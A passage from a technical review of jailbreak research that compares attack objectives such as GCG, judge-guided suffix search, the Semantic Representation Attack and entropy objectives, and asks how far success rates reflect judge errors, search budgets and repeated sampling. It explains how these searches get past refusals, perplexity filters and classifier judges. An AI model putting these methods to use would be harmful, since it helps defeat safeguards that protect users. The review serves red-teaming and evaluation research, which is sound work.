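| Usual opening only | 29 | 35 |
| + random reply | 22 | 36 |
| + opening extended by the model | 24 | 34 |
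| + harmful reply found earlier | 42 | 56 |
| + greedy reply | 66 | 73 |

Adding a random reply did not help, probably because it was usually another refusal, which shows what to avoid but not what to aim for. Adding a harmful reply that the search had already found raised success by about 20 percentage points, and adding the greedy reply raised it by about another 20. The differences among the top three rows are too small to interpret because these tests used only 50 requests, so each one accounts for two percentage points.

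Using the greedy reply may help partly because the final test scores that reply. Once the greedy reply is harmful, the attack accepts only suffixes that keep it harmful, and it finally returns the suffix that scores best on a measure favouring such replies. Standard GCG never checks a reply before it stops. Liao and Sun found that it often passes over suffixes that would have worked, so some of the improvement may come from better selection of the final suffix rather than a better search.

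#### How much the gradient contributes

GCG uses the gradient of its loss to propose token changes and the value of the loss to choose which candidate to keep. In a second experiment on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues varied these two steps separately. They proposed changes at random, with the prefix gradient or with the judge-based gradient, and tried two ways to choose among the candidates.

Random proposals were the worst of the three under either selection method, so the gradients carry some information. But random proposals with judge-based selection beat standard GCG by a large margin. Proposals from the ordinary prefix gradient also worked well, as long as the judge-based loss was used to select among them.

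Ranking the candidates thus appears to be the more valuable part of the method. GCG tests 512 candidates at every step, and Geisler and colleagues suspect that a batch this large and varied usually contains a useful change even when the proposals come from the wrong objective. This agrees with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that a search using random numbers in place of the gradient did about as well as GCG. It also suggests that random-search attacks could use the judge-based loss, although they would still need the model's probabilities for whole replies, which a chat window doesn't show.

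Every version that used the judge-based loss at any point also used it to pick the final suffix, and standard GCG did not. The experiment lacks a version of standard GCG that used a judge only to pick the final suffix, which would show how much of the margin comes from that choice.

### Scores near 0 or 1

The HarmBench judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which makes them a poor guide early in the search. If one suffix makes the origami chatbot refuse flatly and another makes it discuss paper sizes before refusing, the second may be closer to success, but both replies score about 0.

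Geisler and colleagues respond by also having the judge score the beginnings of each reply, at several lengths, so that a reply that starts to answer and then backs out can earn credit for its first part. This helps only to a limited extent, because the judge is instructed to reject very short or vague replies and often gives short beginnings a score of zero. That instruction is sensible for a final verdict, but it is unhelpful during a search, which requires scores that reflect partial progress.

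Scores this extreme also cast doubt on the assumption that the judge is calibrated. A calibrated judge that is nearly always certain must be nearly always right, but on Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled GCG replies, the HarmBench judge agreed with people 87% of the time on average. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work that found safety classifiers to be overconfident, and more so on replies to jailbreak prompts. If the judge is miscalibrated, the expected score is one judge's average verdict rather than the probability of a harmful reply.

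*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) uses Jev, a judge trained to make calibrated decisions, to guide an attack that repeatedly revises a prompt. Jev outputs probabilities without first writing an assessment. Better calibration should make scores between 0 and 1 more informative, but a judge calibrated on one kind of text may not be calibrated on another. The search changes the kind of text the judge receives, favoring whatever raises the score.

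### Exploiting the judge's errors

Some judge errors do not mislead the search. Suppose a judge labels every harmful reply correctly but also labels a fixed share of harmless replies as harmful. The measured success rate is then too high, but it still rises with the true rate, so a search that maximises it will choose the right suffix. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rescored 12 million replies from one model with the HarmBench judge, which was much stricter than the study's main judge. The success levels changed, but the general statistical pattern remained.

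The judge's errors can mislead the search when the share of wrongly accepted replies depends on the suffix. Suppose suffix A makes the origami chatbot give real instructions 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its other replies. Suffix B makes the chatbot write confidently about cranes on building sites. It produces real instructions only 2% of the time, but the judge accepts 40% of the other replies. The measured success rates are 14.5% for A and 41.2% for B, so the search would keep B. The prefix loss can also lead to off-topic replies, but it doesn't tend to favour those the judge wrongly accepts.

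Rainbow Teaming, a system that generates varied adversarial prompts, at first scored each prompt by the probability that a classifier would label the chatbot's reply unsafe. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the search found ways to fool the classifier instead of the chatbot. Rainbow Teaming then switched to a judge that compares replies with one another, which was harder to fool.

#### Evidence from the two HarmBench judges

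In the GCG experiments, Geisler and colleagues used the same judge to guide the attack and to score the results. The success rates hardly changed when the judge read 512 tokens instead of the 128 used in the attack, but this comparison can't reveal errors that the judge makes at both lengths.

The PGD experiments are more informative. They used a smaller HarmBench judge, based on Mistral 7B, during the attack to save memory, and the usual judge, based on Llama 2 13B, for the final test. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each judge counted as successful. Both judges were given 128 tokens.

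| Model | Prefix loss, Mistral judge | Prefix loss, Llama judge | Judge-based loss, Mistral judge | Judge-based loss, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66 | 58 | 96 | 70 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52 | 54 | 93 | 77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 19 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 55 | 60 | 48 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84 | 80 | 97 | 90 |

The Mistral judge's rates were on average 3 points higher than the Llama judge's with the prefix loss. With the judge-based loss, which optimised the Mistral judge's scores, the gap was about 13 points on average and 26 on Gemma 1.1 2B. On Llama 3, the Mistral judge rated the two attacks equally, but the Llama judge rated the judge-based attack 7 points worse.

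The wider gap could mean that the search partly overfit to the Mistral judge. A search that runs for thousands of steps and keeps the highest-scoring suffix will tend to keep some suffixes that the judge mistakenly scored too high. The gap may also have widened because borderline replies became more common, and judges disagree most about those.

Most of the improvement still remained when the judge changed. When the Llama judge read the full 512 tokens, the judge-based loss led by 5 to 30 points on all five models. This is reasonable evidence of a real gain, but not proof, because both judges come from the same benchmark and may make the same errors.

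Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's faults affect their objective, and report no systematic problems in a random selection of successful replies. But at least one of the replies they print looks doubtful. The user asked how to download pirated files without getting caught, and the reply opens by advising the user to avoid copyrighted or illegal content.

#### Evidence from other judges

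*A Coin Flip for Safety* classifies the attack as "explicit judge hacking" because it optimises a judge's score, but notes that its designers did not intend it to exploit mistakes. The study tested how well another judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless replies by Llama 3.1 8B. It measured the probability that JailJudge would score a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. JailJudge reached 0.64 on replies to ordinary GCG and 0.48 on replies to the judge-based version.

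The judge-based attack's replies were therefore harder to assess, but it is less clear that this was because the attack exploited its judge. JailJudge was not the judge that Geisler and colleagues optimised against, and people had labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The study also tracked the judges' accuracy during several attacks' searches and found no steady fall, although one might expect a fall if the searches were finding more and more errors. The filtering by StrongREJECT limits this result too.

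The 300-step comparison by Xiu and colleagues also included the judge-based attack, with GPT-4o scoring the replies. The results are mixed.

| Model | GCG with the usual prefix (%) | Judge-based attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 27 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 | 64 |
| Mistral | 22 | 65 |
| Llama-3 | 42 | 27 |

The large gains on three models suggest that the attack does more than exploit one family of judges. On Llama-3, however, it did worse than ordinary GCG, whereas Geisler and colleagues had seen success double. The shorter search may have ended before the attack found enough harmful replies to learn from, but the two tests also used different requests and judges.

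Xiu and colleagues' own attack averaged 99% in that comparison, but GPT-4o both chose the attack's targets and judged whether it succeeded, so the same objection applies to that figure. They also describe a version that uses leave-one-out weights for the four best replies, with a cap so that the search can't keep gaining by making a bad reply less and less likely, but they give no results for it.

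#### Measuring exploitation separately

If a judge was already wrong about 10% of replies before the search began, that level of error does not show that the search exploited it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) separates existing errors from exploitation in a different setting, where a judge's verdicts are the only reward for training a model to solve problems with known answers. It counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and treats them as exploitation only if their share is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. A tester could do something similar for a suffix attack by hand-labelling replies from the start and end of the search.

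The same study suggests that a flaw in the judge does harm only if the optimiser encounters it. In one control, the judge accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around its result, and the model learned to exploit this after about 300 accepted examples. In a run where the model had not first learned to give unboxed answers, it produced only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

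A suffix search samples far fewer replies than that, which should make it less likely to find a rare flaw in the judge. But the judge-based attack keeps a high-scoring reply and steers towards it, so a single mistaken score can influence many later steps. Many of these mistakes would be caught if an unrelated judge ran the final test and people read some of the replies it accepted, though not the mistakes that both judges make.

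## Objectives that target meaning

Like Geisler and colleagues, Lian and colleagues use the HarmBench judge during the search, but they use it to check whether a reply has a particular meaning. Any reply with that meaning meets the target of their Semantic Representation Attack (SRA). For the chatbot that refuses origami questions, "Here are the folds for a paper crane" and "To make a crane, take a square sheet" would both qualify.

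### A set of replies as the target

For a request q and a suffix s, SRA's stated aim is to maximise:

total probability(s) = sum of P(y | q + s) over every reply y with the target meaning

This is the ideal objective without the logarithm, and nobody can compute it directly. Lian and colleagues also require every reply in the set to have a probability above some threshold δ.

The condition is stricter than a successful attack requires. Suppose there are ten acceptable ways to explain a paper crane and δ is 5%. Suffix A makes the chatbot give one explanation 90% of the time and each of the other nine 0.5% of the time. Suffix B makes it give each explanation 6% of the time. Suffix A gets an acceptable explanation 94.5% of the time and suffix B only 60%, but only B meets the condition, because every explanation has a probability above 5%. With δ fixed at 5%, fewer than 20 replies could meet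 the condition together, and there are far more than 20 ways to word a set of folding instructions. In practice, attackers drop the condition and search for a single reply.

### What the coherence theorem proves

Lian and colleagues call a text coherent if its perplexity is low. They claim that a coherent suffix that produces one harmful reply also makes other replies with the same meaning likely, and their main theorem is supposed to prove this. If the claim is true, a search could target one reply without having to target the others separately.

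Take two replies with the same meaning, y₁ and y₂. The theorem assumes that the request, the suffix and y₁, read as one text, have a perplexity below a threshold τ. It concludes that:

P(y₂ | q + s) > δ / (D + ε), where D = log P(y₁ | q + s) − log P(y₂ | q + s)

The assumption gives a lower bound δ on the probability of y₁, and ε is a small constant. If the replies differ in length, the theorem compares only as many tokens as the shorter reply has.

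D measures only how much more probable one reply is than the other, although Lian and colleagues describe it as a distance between them. By the definition of D, the probability of y₂ equals the probability of y₁ divided by exp(D). Since y₁ has a probability above δ, y₂ must have a probability above δ / exp(D). This is true of any two texts, even if y₁ gave folding instructions and y₂ were a refusal.

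Shared meaning enters the proof only afterwards, as an expectation that D will be small for replies that mean the same thing. Thompson and Sklar's figures are evidence against that expectation. On a plain, coherent request with no suffix, Llama-3-8B's preference for opening with "Here" rather than "Sure" gives a D of about 20 on the first token alone.

The printed bound is also stronger than the one the proof derives, because the last step replaces exp(D + ε) with D + ε, which is always smaller. Suppose y₁ has a probability of 10%, y₂ has 0.1% and δ is 5%, so D is 4.6. The derived lower bound on y₂'s probability is then 0.05%, which is correct, but the printed one is 1.1%, which is higher than the actual probability. Lian and colleagues defend the step on the grounds that it keeps replies in the same order of distance, but that doesn't make the inequality true.

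The proof depends surprisingly little on the coherence of the suffix. The assumption concerns the average over the whole text, so a less probable suffix can satisfy it only if the reply is more predictable, which raises the guaranteed probability of y₁. That guaranteed probability is tiny in any case. In practice Lian and colleagues set δ to the product of 1/τ over the tokens of the reply, which is about one in ten trillion for τ = 20 and a ten-token reply.

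So the theorem does not support the claim, which has to rest on experiments. Lian and colleagues optimised suffixes for one affirmative opening and printed six replies, all to the same request, that began with a different one. They conclude that the effect is reliable. They also print two replies that go straight into the answer, and a diagram of likely replies to one request on Llama 3.1 8B.

These examples show that a readable suffix can lead to several wordings of an answer, but not that readability is the reason, because they include no unreadable suffixes for comparison. Geisler and colleagues' attack, which puts no limit on how strange a suffix can be, also produced harmful replies while the fixed opening was becoming less likely. To test whether readability matters, one could take readable and unreadable suffixes that make one harmful reply equally likely, then compare how often each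 kind leads to other wordings of that reply.

### The search

SRA builds its suffix from left to right without gradients, but it needs the model's token probabilities. It starts from the plain request. At each step, the chatbot replies to every candidate, and the HarmBench judge checks whether any reply complies. If one does, the search stops. Otherwise, the search extends each candidate by one token, using only tokens to which the chatbot assigns a high enough probability given the text so far (above 5% in the timed tests).

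This procedure does not estimate or maximise a total probability. The judge's verdicts determine when the search stops, but the algorithm as printed does not use them to choose which suffixes to try next. The search moves on in the same way whether the reply is a flat refusal or gives half the folds before refusing. In Geisler and colleagues' attack, by contrast, a harmful reply changes the loss that ranks the next candidates.

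The reply's tokens must also have a geometric mean probability above 1/τ, or 5% when τ is 20. Tokens in a greedy reply rarely have a probability below 5%, so this test rules out few replies, and the result depends almost entirely on the judge.

On ten models where SRA succeeded on every request, the successful suffixes averaged only 1.3 to 2.6 tokens, whereas GCG's usually have 20. A 5% threshold allows at most 20 suffixes of one token, 400 of two and 8,000 of three. The main experiment adjusted the threshold for each model, so the real counts will differ, but it allowed 25,000 nodes in the search tree, each a candidate suffix. At a 5% threshold, that would cover every permitted suffix of up to three tokens. SRA is therefore closer to trying every short, natural way of continuing a request than to optimising one suffix.

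Its success therefore shows something different from GCG's. If a chatbot refuses a request but answers when the user adds two ordinary words, its refusal is fragile, whether or not the theory is correct.

### Results on 18 models

Lian and colleagues tested SRA on 300 HarmBench requests, leaving out those that ask for copyrighted text. SRA had the highest success rate on 16 of 18 models. The table compares its success rates, in percent, on some of these models with those of GCG and of the request with no suffix.

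| Model | Plain request | GCG | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 46.3 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 15.7 | 45.0 |
| R2D2 7B | 24.5 | 10.5 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 28.3 | 51.7 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.8 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 84.5 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 18 | 43.4 | 69.8 | 89.4 |

Models that rarely refuse raise the average considerably. Plain requests already succeeded 43% of the time, and Zephyr has had little or no safety training. SRA scored below 94% only on the models in the first three rows, where its results were mixed. It beat GCG by 29 percentage points on Llama 3.1 and lost by 16 on Llama 2. On R2D2, whose developers trained it against GCG, SRA did much better than GCG but far worse than TAP, which uses a second language model to reword the request and succeeded 77% of the time.

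The 45% rate for Llama 3.1 also depends on the number of attempts. It rose above 80% with more attempts, and Lian and colleagues stopped there because of the cost.

The 100% on DeepSeek R1 does not establish how often the model's final answer would have been harmful. The model reasons before it replies, and the experiment cut every output off at 512 tokens. Both DeepSeek outputs printed in the paper end while the model is still reasoning, so the judge apparently scored the reasoning. One of these outputs includes a statement that the claim the model was asked to defend is untrue.

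### Where the gain comes from

In the HarmBench protocol, the same judge stops the search and scores the outcome. An SRA success therefore means that the judge accepted at least one reply out of as many as 25,000. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless reply in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a thousand harmless replies. Real errors are not independent, because replies to similar suffixes resemble one another, but the judge's first mistake still ends the search and counts as a success.

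Lian and colleagues defend their choice of judge by citing its 93% agreement with human labels, and they leave other judges to future work. The 93% figure comes from HarmBench's own validation data, not from replies that a search had selected because the judge accepted them.

Some of the printed examples of success look doubtful. In one, Llama 3.1 is asked to argue that cigarettes are healthy and responds with an obvious parody that mentions the reader poisoning themselves. That doesn't seem to be the persuasive text requested.

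The search budgets also differ. A GCG run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step computes the loss of 256,000 suffixes but normally submits only one to the judge. SRA tries far fewer suffixes, but the judge evaluates a reply to each. Checking more candidates can make a large difference even if the target stays the same. When Liao and Sun checked every candidate from a GCG search that still targeted the affirmative prefix, they found working suffixes for far more requests.

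BEAST is the closest thing to a control. It also builds readable suffixes from likely tokens, but it ranks them by the probability of a fixed opening. The next table gives success rates (%) on AdvBench requests after 15 and 60 seconds on the same GPU.

| Model | BEAST, 15 s | SRA, 15 s | BEAST, 60 s | SRA, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 77.1 | 95.8 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 37.7 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 93.1 |
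| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 99.8 |

On the two Vicuna models, most of SRA's lead over BEAST disappears within a minute, so a fixed opening seems to slow a search for readable suffixes more than it limits it. On Mistral, the lead is still 43 points. This is the paper's best evidence that requiring one opening makes the attack less effective, since BEAST may reject working suffixes that don't make "Sure" more likely. But SRA also checks the replies during the search, which BEAST doesn't, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead comes from each difference.

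The evaluation lacks a version of SRA that uses the same likely tokens and judges the same number of replies, but ranks its candidates by the affirmative prefix. Without that comparison, the results support the combination of readable suffixes, many attempts and a judge that stops the search, but provide little evidence about the objective by itself.

The readable search produces readable suffixes. After a minute of searching on Vicuna 7B, the prompts had an average perplexity of 19, compared with 27 for the plain requests. A filter that rejected anything above five times the plain requests' average blocked almost none of them. When the filter's threshold was set at that average, 92% of attacks still succeeded on Vicuna 7B, but only 6% did on Vicuna 13B.

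### The 2026 extension

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian et al., May 2026) extended the tests to 26 open models. The original attack had an average success rate of 84.4%. A new version, SRA+, averaged 99.7% with a tenth of the search budget. It succeeded on every request to 24 of the models, 99.3% of requests to a Qwen3 reasoning model and 93% to R2D2.

The objective is the same as before. The changes are in the search:

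- Vicuna 7B, rather than the attacked model, supplies the probabilities that determine which tokens the suffix may contain.
- The suffix can grow by several tokens at a time.
- A list of refusal phrases screens out obvious refusals before the judge reads the rest.

On Llama 2 70B, the attack's success rate rose from 17% to 100%, compared with 52% for GCG. The phrase list saves time but can't turn a failure into a success, so the improvement must come from the other two changes. Lian and colleagues emphasise the use of Vicuna. They found that Llama 2 concentrates its probability on very few next tokens, which left the original search with few suffixes to try. Vicuna spreads its probability over more tokens.

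On Llama 2, the original SRA targeted meaning but did worse than GCG, which targeted a fixed opening. SRA beat GCG only after a change in which suffixes it tried, which is evidence against the idea that targeting meaning made the attack work.

The number of attempts on the attacked model is also unclear, because the printed algorithm computes the reply's probability with Vicuna but doesn't specify which model writes the reply that the judge reads. If Vicuna writes it, the 100% success rate on Llama 2 would be pure transfer, which would be extraordinary. If the attacked model writes it, which seems more likely, each request gets up to 2,500 attempts.

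#### Transfer and commercial models

Another theorem in the 2026 paper, on transfer between models, bounds how much two models can differ in their probability of giving a harmful reply to a coherent prompt. The bound adds the largest difference on perfectly natural prompts to however much larger the difference can get on any prompt below the perplexity threshold. That sum is the largest difference on any prompt below the threshold, so the theorem shows only that no prompt in a set produces a difference above the set's maximum. The same is true of any set of prompts, coherent or not, and the theorem doesn't give a numerical value for the difference.

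The transfer results are better support. Suffixes that SRA found on Vicuna 7B in 15 seconds worked on Vicuna 13B 84% of the time, compared with 16% for BEAST. Oddly, suffixes found on Mistral worked on Vicuna 13B 95% of the time, compared with 87% for suffixes found on Vicuna 13B itself. This may be partly because larger models are slower to search. SRA can also return several suffixes for one request, which would raise the transfer rate if a single working suffix counted as success.

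Success rates are much lower on commercial models than on open ones. The table gives the percentages for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, neither of which is current.

| Model | Plain request | PAIR | TAP | SRA | SRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 18.7 |

On GPT-4.1, SRA+ led TAP by about ten requests out of 300, which is too small a lead to mean much. The GPT-5 result is more impressive because every older attack in the comparison failed completely. It again depended on the search. When the suffix grew by one token at a time, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as for the original SRA. The rate was 16.7% with two tokens at a time, 18.7% with four, and 16.0% with eight, and these three are too close to rank.

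Lian and colleagues attribute the low rate on GPT-5 mainly to a separate content filter, which they believe often intervened after the model had begun a harmful reply. But the error message they print refers to "the prompt triggering Azure OpenAI's content management policy", which suggests that the filter blocked the request itself. Nobody knows what GPT-5 would have written in those cases, and the 18.7% measures the model and its filter together.

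### Meaning as a loss

In *SEMINAR*, Yang, Weng and colleagues (2025) put meaning into the loss, whereas SRA uses it only to decide when to stop. Their attack rewards a suffix when the model's output is similar in meaning to an affirmative target, even if the words differ. Like DSN, it gives early tokens more weight to counter token shift. They report that it beats their baselines and transfers well.

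A similarity loss can guide the search at every step and measure partial progress, which a yes-or-no judge can't. However, SEMINAR still aims for an affirmative response, and a chatbot can agree to explain how to fold a paper crane without explaining it. Also, "I can't show you how to fold a paper crane" shares its topic and most of its words with "I can show you how to fold a paper crane", and a similarity measure that rates the two as close would reward a refusal.

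## Objectives that count on repeated sampling

Most of the attacks described so far look for a suffix that works on the first try. But a chatbot that samples its words can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and temperature 0 should always give the same greedy reply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the decision to refuse or comply flipped when the same prompt ran again. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Judging each prompt by a single reply misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

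### How small chances add up

If each reply to a prompt has a probability p of being harmful, and the replies are independent, then:

P(at least one harmful reply in K) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each reply has a probability p = 2% of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A tester who looked at only one reply would probably have called the prompt safe.

Large numbers of users create the same problem even if no one keeps retrying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of finding none, but a million replies will include about ten.

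The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average success rate in it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose ten test requests have an average success rate of 2% per reply. If each has a 2% chance, about 64% of them will succeed within 50 replies. If one has a 20% chance and the other nine have none, the average is still 2%, but only that one request will ever succeed.

The spread of these chances also determines which attack looks best. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One added suffixes written by a trained model, and the other randomly scrambled the letters of the request. The suffixes did better with one try, but scrambling was ahead by 15 tries and led 93% to 75% after 1,000.

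Success over 1,000 tries is hard to estimate from only 100. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of failing all of the first 100. A tester who then assumed its chance was zero would predict that it never succeeds, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the per-try chances of all the requests, which cut the average forecast error from 12.0 to 1.7 percentage points. The resulting curve closely resembles the one *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found by experiment, in which success grows roughly as a power law in the number of tries.

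Repeated sampling can produce harmful replies even without an attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models, a language-model judge found at least one harmful reply for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Refusal matching gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as a success.

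Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies per plain request at a very high temperature and got 83% on the same model. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% with about as many attempts, though with a slightly different judge. Many of the requests were mild, such as asking for tips on using dating apps, so the 83% overstates the danger. Even so, an attack with 50 attempts needs to beat 50 replies to the plain request before we can credit its suffixes.

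### What a search step costs

A tester with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between improving the suffix and sampling replies. Beyer and colleagues studied this trade-off with five attacks on four models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompts from every step of each attack, sampled replies at temperature 0.7, and counted a request as a success if StrongREJECT scored any reply above 0.5.

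The table shows how much computation one search step takes, as a multiple of what one 256-token reply takes, followed by success rates in percent for two of the models. AutoDAN here is the attack that evolves hand-written prompts, and REINFORCE-GCG is the judge-based attack by Geisler and colleagues.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in replies | Gemma 3 1B, 1 reply | Gemma 3 1B, 50 replies | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 reply | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 replies |
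|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 | 18 | 44 | 12 | 36 |
| BEAST | 45 | 9 | 27 | 21 | 52 |
| GCG | 92 | 25 | 73 | 32 | 65 |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 61 | 96 | 71 | 96 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37 | 84 | 37 | 68 |

A GCG run of 250 steps takes as much computation as generating about 23,000 replies, yet the standard procedure draws only one reply, at the end. Drawing 50 would take about as much computation as half a search step. Beyer and colleagues found that testers could match the standard attacks' harm scores with the least computation by drawing 100 to 200 replies and running far fewer steps, which reduced the computation by a factor of up to 100. With equal computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Drawing all the replies at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

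These savings are in arithmetic operations, not time. A model generates a reply one token at a time, which uses a graphics processor inefficiently unless the model generates many replies at once. The published figures also appear to leave out the judge, which has to process every reply.

Sampling more replies changed which model looked safer. With one reply per request, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Under the judge-based attack, the two models were level with one reply and 16 points apart with 50. Llama's chances of success must be concentrated on fewer requests. If every request to Llama had a 32% chance of success per reply, nearly all would succeed within 50 replies, but about a third did not.

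#### More replies, more chances for the judge to be wrong

To check how much the judge's mistakes had inflated these rates, two people labelled 400 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Only 59% of the flagged replies from the standard single-reply tests were actually harmful. The figure was 54% when StrongREJECT had flagged just one of many replies to the same request.

Beyer and colleagues used these figures to correct their results, which lowered the single-reply rates more than the multi-reply rates. GCG's rate on Gemma fell from 25% to 20% with one reply, but only from 73% to 70% with 50, because most successful requests had several flagged replies. If five flagged replies each have a 54% chance of being harmful, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 98%.

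But replies to the same suffix often share the same fault, so the corrected rates for 50 replies could still be too high. The ranking of Gemma and Llama is less likely to be an artefact, because the correction barely changed the gap between them.

### An objective without a target

The usual target loss rewards a suffix for making one opening very likely. Someone who can draw many replies doesn't need that. It may be enough to stop the chatbot from opening with a refusal every time, and Beyer and colleagues designed an objective for this purpose that has no target phrase at all. It maximises the entropy of the reply's first token, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens:

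entropy(s) = −sum over allowed tokens v of P(v | q + s) × log P(v | q + s)

The allowed tokens exclude control tokens, such as the end-of-text token, and the probabilities are over the allowed tokens only. The loss is the negative entropy.

Suppose the origami chatbot opens with "I" 98% of the time, as in "I can't help with that", and with "Sure" and "Here" 1% of the time each. The entropy of the first token is 0.11. If a suffix changes the probabilities to 40%, 30% and 30%, the entropy rises to 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The chatbot now opens 60% of its replies with "Sure" or "Here", and some of those may continue with folding instructions.

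This objective is also misspecified, since a chatbot could vary its openings among "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" and still refuse every time. It can also rank a worse suffix above a better one. A suffix that made the chatbot open with "Here" and give full instructions every time would have zero entropy, the worst possible value. Raising entropy makes sense only if some of the new openings lead to answers and the tester samples enough replies to find them.

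Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with both objectives. The table lists the success rates in percent, first for the affirmative prefix and then for entropy.

| Model | 5 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 1 reply | 250 steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 / 11 | 44 / 56 | 20 / 6 | 87 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 / 23 | 46 / 64 | 37 / 29 | 79 / 84 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 11 / 7 |
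| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 0 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 1 | 52 / 55 |

The entropy objective had its clearest advantage early in optimization. After five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 64% of requests within 50 replies, compared with 46% for the prefix objective. Requests without a suffix also reached 46% within 50 replies, so five steps of optimizing for the prefix brought no improvement on this measure.

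After 250 steps, the entropy objective beat the prefix on two models and lost on two, by three to eight requests out of 100. The two were therefore roughly level when the tester could draw 50 replies. With a single reply, the prefix did better on all four models. This is expected, because the prefix loss rewards making one compliant opening dominant and the entropy loss penalises it. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting a search with entropy and then switching to the prefix.

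Raising the temperature also makes replies more varied, but it affects every token. On Llama 3.1 8B, success with plain requests peaked near temperature 1, then fell as the replies became incoherent. Sampling 1,000 replies to each plain request reached 65% success, compared with 84% for 50 replies after a full entropy search. The entropy objective randomises only the first word, so the model can write normally after that. Extending the objective to later tokens did not help and sometimes produced incoherent text.

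An objective with no target also avoids errors in the target text. For one request about a scam, HarmBench's prescribed opening names the wrong kind of scam. GCG with the prefix objective got the model to write about the wrong scam, while the entropy version got a reply about the one requested.

### Fewer refusals, but not more harmful answers

The attacks' success rates leave open what the search changes in the replies. The probability of a harmful reply has two factors:

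P(harmful) = P(not a refusal) × P(harmful | not a refusal)

Suppose the origami chatbot answers 10% of the time, and 40% of those answers contain usable instructions, so it gives usable instructions in 4% of replies. A suffix could make it answer 60% of the time, with the same 40% of answers usable, which would raise the success rate to 24%. That is six times as high, although the answers would be no better.

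This is close to what Beyer and colleagues observed. StrongREJECT's scores fell into rough clusters for refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant replies, and harmful replies. As GCG ran, refusals became rarer, but the harmful share of the remaining replies stayed almost constant on all four models except the Llama 2 variant. Changing the score threshold for harmful replies made little difference to this pattern.

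The researchers first suspected the affirmative prefix, because that target does not reward improving a reply that already complies. But the judge-based attack showed nearly the same pattern, although its loss is supposed to reward harmful content directly. To test whether the original mismatch between judges was the cause, they repeated that attack using StrongREJECT both to guide the search and to score the results, and got similar results. They have no explanation, but one possibility is that the attack's starting example, usually the affirmative prefix, keeps steering the search towards compliance in general.

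Other attacks changed even less. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as they ran. The rest owed much of their success to a good starting prompt or to the number of replies sampled.

The main tests behind this finding used only models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and a judge that is wrong about 40% of the replies it flags could hide a real change in their content. Even so, the finding implies that when a judge-based loss doubles a success rate, the whole increase could come from fewer refusals, without the answers becoming more harmful.

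#### Measuring the answers separately

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the quality of the answers without a judge. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then attacked the models and checked whether their answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy lost, counting only questions the model did not refuse. Some attacks that nearly always got past the refusals barely reduced accuracy, while others cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack's success at preventing refusals is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the answers that follow.

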